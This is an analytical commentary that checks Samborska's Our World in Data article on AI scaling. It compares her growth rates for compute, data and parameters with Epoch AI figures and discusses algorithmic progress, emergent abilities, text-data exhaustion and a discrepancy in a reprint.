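| Training compute | Doubles every 6 months | 4 times | 5 times (frontier language models since 2020) |
| Chip performance per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | 1.3 times | 1.5 times (since 2023) |

The compute trend has held up well. Grok-3, released a month after the article, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10²⁶ FLOP. In 2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the record in Samborska's article. The higher growth rate in the last column covers only the leading language models, so it doesn't show that compute growth has sped up.

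Her figures for individual datasets are less certain. She gives 4 billion tokens for GPT-2 and almost 13 trillion for GPT-4, an increase of more than 3,000 times. A later table from Epoch AI lists 11 billion data points for GPT-2 and 4.9 trillion for GPT-4, an increase of about 450 times. Samborska also calculates that GPT-4's training data was over 2,000 times the length of English Wikipedia. It would be about 800 times the length using Epoch AI's later figure, if each data point is counted as a token.

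Estimates of how fast language datasets grow also differ. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that they grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, based on about 80 models. This is slower than both figures in the table.

### Do the three growth rates fit together?

Data, parameters and compute are not three independent causes of progress. Because a language model's compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, growth in the other two largely determines growth in compute. This gives a simple check on Samborska's numbers, since the yearly factor for compute should be the product of the other two:

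- With data doubling every ten months: 2 × 2.3 = 4.6
- With data doubling every nine months: 2 × 2.5 = 5.0

Her figure for compute growth is 4 times a year. She gives a doubling time of "approximately" six months, while the formula implies 5.1 to 5.5 months. Over 14 years, this gap compounds to a factor of 7 to 25. That is a large difference, but growth of 4 times a year multiplies compute by about 270 million over the same period, so the figures agree on the rough scale of the increase.

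These figures need not match exactly, because the doubling times are rounded and each describes a separate trend line. The lines also cover somewhat different sets of models, because Epoch AI has a dataset size but no compute figure for many systems. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) measures data in images for vision, words for language and timesteps for games. The factor of 6 applies to tokens, so it has no clear meaning for a trend that mixes these units.

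The dataset figures count each data point once, but a model uses compute every time it processes one. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, so with 11 billion tokens the formula gives 1.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI's figure is 1.9 × 10²¹, as if the model had gone through its data about 19 times. For Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Epoch AI has 3.8 × 10²⁵. If newer models generally repeat their data less, compute will grow more slowly than the product of parameters and dataset size, as it does in Samborska's figures. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token also lower compute relative to that product.

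Under the formula, doubling both a model's data and its parameters requires four times as much compute. This growth is quadratic, so Samborska's statement that models need "exponentially more" computation as their data and parameters grow is incorrect. Compute has grown exponentially over time because developers kept multiplying both.

The claim that all three need to grow together was already weakening when she published it. Five weeks earlier, Erdil (2024) had estimated in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters but its successor GPT-4o had only about 200 billion. He based these estimates on the speed and price at which OpenAI offered the models, and thought the GPT-4o figure could be off by a factor of two.

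Erdil's main explanation is that millions of people had started using these models. A smaller model costs less to run, so developers trained smaller models on more text than would be ideal if training were the only cost. They also trained small models to imitate larger ones. Training compute could therefore keep rising while model size fell. Samborska's yearly doubling is a trend across all notable models since 2010, so it can be right for the whole period even if the trend reversed at the end.

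Erdil expected model sizes to recover and gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. Qwen3.8, which Our World in Data added in August 2026, fits this forecast with 2.4 trillion parameters. But the largest models seem to have grown much more slowly than doubling every year. The consultancy Omdia estimated their growth at around 5% a year since 2021, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as "small" models scale up* (2026).

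### Scale or better algorithms?

Samborska's three inputs leave out algorithms. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names compute, data and algorithmic advances as its three drivers of progress. A better algorithm lets developers reach the same performance with less compute, which raises the question of how much progress came from algorithms and how much from compute.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide a way to estimate this. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models and related it to training compute:

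capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b rises as algorithms improve. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within the same Llama family, which share their algorithms and data, and got an average of 0.168. Multiplying compute by five, about a year's growth for frontier language models, would then add 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units. The best models actually improved by about 0.55 units a year, so compute would account for roughly half of the improvement.

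This split is rough because the value of k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across three Llama families, which would put compute's share between about 35% and 60%. The team's central estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold each year. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* combines a threefold gain from algorithms with a fourfold increase in compute and attributes about 40% of the total to algorithms.

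By these estimates, Samborska is right that "a lot" of the improvement came from scale. The subtitle's stronger claim, that scale mattered more than breakthroughs, is plausible but far from certain.

The formula also implies that going from GPT-4's score of 1.60 to GPT-5's 2.65 through scale alone, without better algorithms, would take about 500 times as much compute. *The Scaling Paradox* points out that people would normally take such a steep increase in inputs as a sign that an approach was not scaling successfully. Larger systems do perform better, as Samborska writes, but each similar step up in capability requires multiplying the compute again.

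Scale and algorithms are also hard to separate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed without each one. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

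Two changes that help more as compute grows made up 88% of the gain the researchers could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The first was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. In their experiments, the transformer was 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. The second was a better balance between parameters and data. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, so the results for large models are extrapolations.

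This partly supports Samborska's emphasis on scale, because the largest algorithmic gains required a lot of compute. But it also means scaling worked so well partly because of a breakthrough. Samborska cites "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, for her statement that much of the progress came from scaling up existing systems.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that recent algorithms have favoured large scale but suggests another possible reason. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they may have looked for algorithms that would use it. With less compute, they might have found different ones.

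### Compute spent on answers

Samborska defines scaling as increasing the inputs used in training. She adds that some organisations had started to use more compute when a model responds, and gives OpenAI's o1 as an example. o1 was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer.

Reasoning models have turned out to be much more important than a single sentence suggests. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made that September from the earlier trend would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They regard reasoning models as a notable algorithmic improvement.

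Fully explaining progress since late 2024 therefore requires at least one input beyond Samborska's three. Scale could still be the main explanation, since reasoning models use much more compute per answer. Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that the story of AI progress was "dominated by scale", meaning compute, power and data.

### Do abilities appear abruptly?

Samborska's example of an ability that appears suddenly is three-digit addition. Small language models struggled with it, but models above a certain size could do it easily. She calls this an "abrupt leap" and cites *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not.

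Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test that included three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. The "certain size" at which an ability appears therefore depends on the kind of model, and Wei and colleagues add that better training data may lower it.

In a footnote, Samborska concedes that the leap may depend on how researchers measure performance. Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument in 2023. Suppose a test uses addition problems with four-digit answers and gives credit only if all four digits are right. If a model's errors are independent, it gets about 6% of the answers right when it gets each digit right half the time, and about 66% when it gets each digit right 90% of the time. The underlying skill can improve steadily while the test score seems to jump.

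Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves. For six tasks with apparent jumps, they found that small models were already assigning more probability to the correct answers while their test scores remained near chance. But they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tests, which the all-or-nothing marking of long answers can't explain.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that smooth measures can mislead too, including the Brier score, which compares a model's probabilities with the correct answers. On questions with four options, a model that always chooses the first option with certainty scores 1.5 if the correct answers are spread evenly. A model that gives every option 25% gets a better, lower score of 0.75, although neither model has learned anything about the questions.

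More recent experiments suggest that chance plays a part. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same size from different random starting points. On some tasks, the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, even with a smooth measure. The probability of being in the successful group changed gradually as size increased. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found something similar during training, using ten versions of each of five small models. An ability appeared suddenly when a model learned which parts of the text to connect for that task.

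Samborska's main text is therefore too definite about addition, and her footnote is closer to the evidence. Her concern about unexpected behaviour still holds, because a model can gain an ability suddenly even if the odds of gaining it change smoothly. But her conclusion that people should track data, parameters and compute follows less directly. Those figures can show that developers are training models larger than any tested before, but not which abilities the models will have, especially if two models with identical inputs can turn out differently.

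### When might the text run out?

Samborska warns that developers may eventually run out of high-quality human writing, and that some researchers expect this "within the next few decades". Villalobos and colleagues, whose paper she cites, expect models to use up the available public text much sooner, between 2026 and 2032 and most likely in 2028. They expect it to happen a year or two earlier if developers train models on more text than is ideal for their size.

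The estimate starts with the size of the web. Google's index has about 250 billion pages with an average of 7,000 bytes of text each, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. This gives around 440 trillion tokens, close to the paper's central estimate of 510 trillion. Only 10–40% of that is good enough to use, but developers can usefully train on it a few times, so the effective supply is about 400 trillion.

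The largest datasets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, a fortieth of the 400 trillion available. They would reach that limit in a little over four years, or around 2028, at the paper's growth rate of 2.4 times a year, and in about three and a half years at Samborska's rate of 3 times a year. Her "few decades" therefore conflicts with her own figures as well as with the paper.

Adding private messages and closed social media would delay the date by only about a year and a half and raise serious privacy problems. Villalobos and colleagues still think developers will probably get past the limit by training models more efficiently and using other kinds of data and AI-generated text.

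Samborska is more worried about AI-generated text, which she writes could make models less accurate and more repetitive. The paper describes the same danger but calls the evidence mixed. AI-generated data has worked well in mathematics, programming and games, where answers are relatively easy to check, and mixing it with human writing reduces the risk.

### The reprint and a missing sentence

The technology site Singularity Hub reprinted the article, as Our World in Data's licence allows anyone to do if they give credit. The reprint includes a sentence about training costs of up to $40 million. That sentence is not in the copies of the original that Our World in Data archived in September, October and November 2026.

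Our World in Data probably removed it. The November copy carries a notice that the site's articles are "often changed", and someone edited this one. A March 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki's *Scaling Up AI* has "Epoch" where the later copies have "Epoch AI". Our World in Data also seems to have retired its chart of training costs, *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2024). The chart was still online in September 2025, but by October 2026 its address led to Samborska's article.

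The chart used a study by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, who found in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that hardware and energy costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Epoch AI now puts the growth in training costs at a factor of 3.5 a year, so a figure of $40 million would soon have been out of date. But Singularity Hub may have added the sentence, which can't be checked without a copy from January 2025.

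Samborska promised monthly updates to the key metrics, and Our World in Data has kept updating the charts, but in November 2026 the article's text also still gave the compute and parameter records from when she wrote it.
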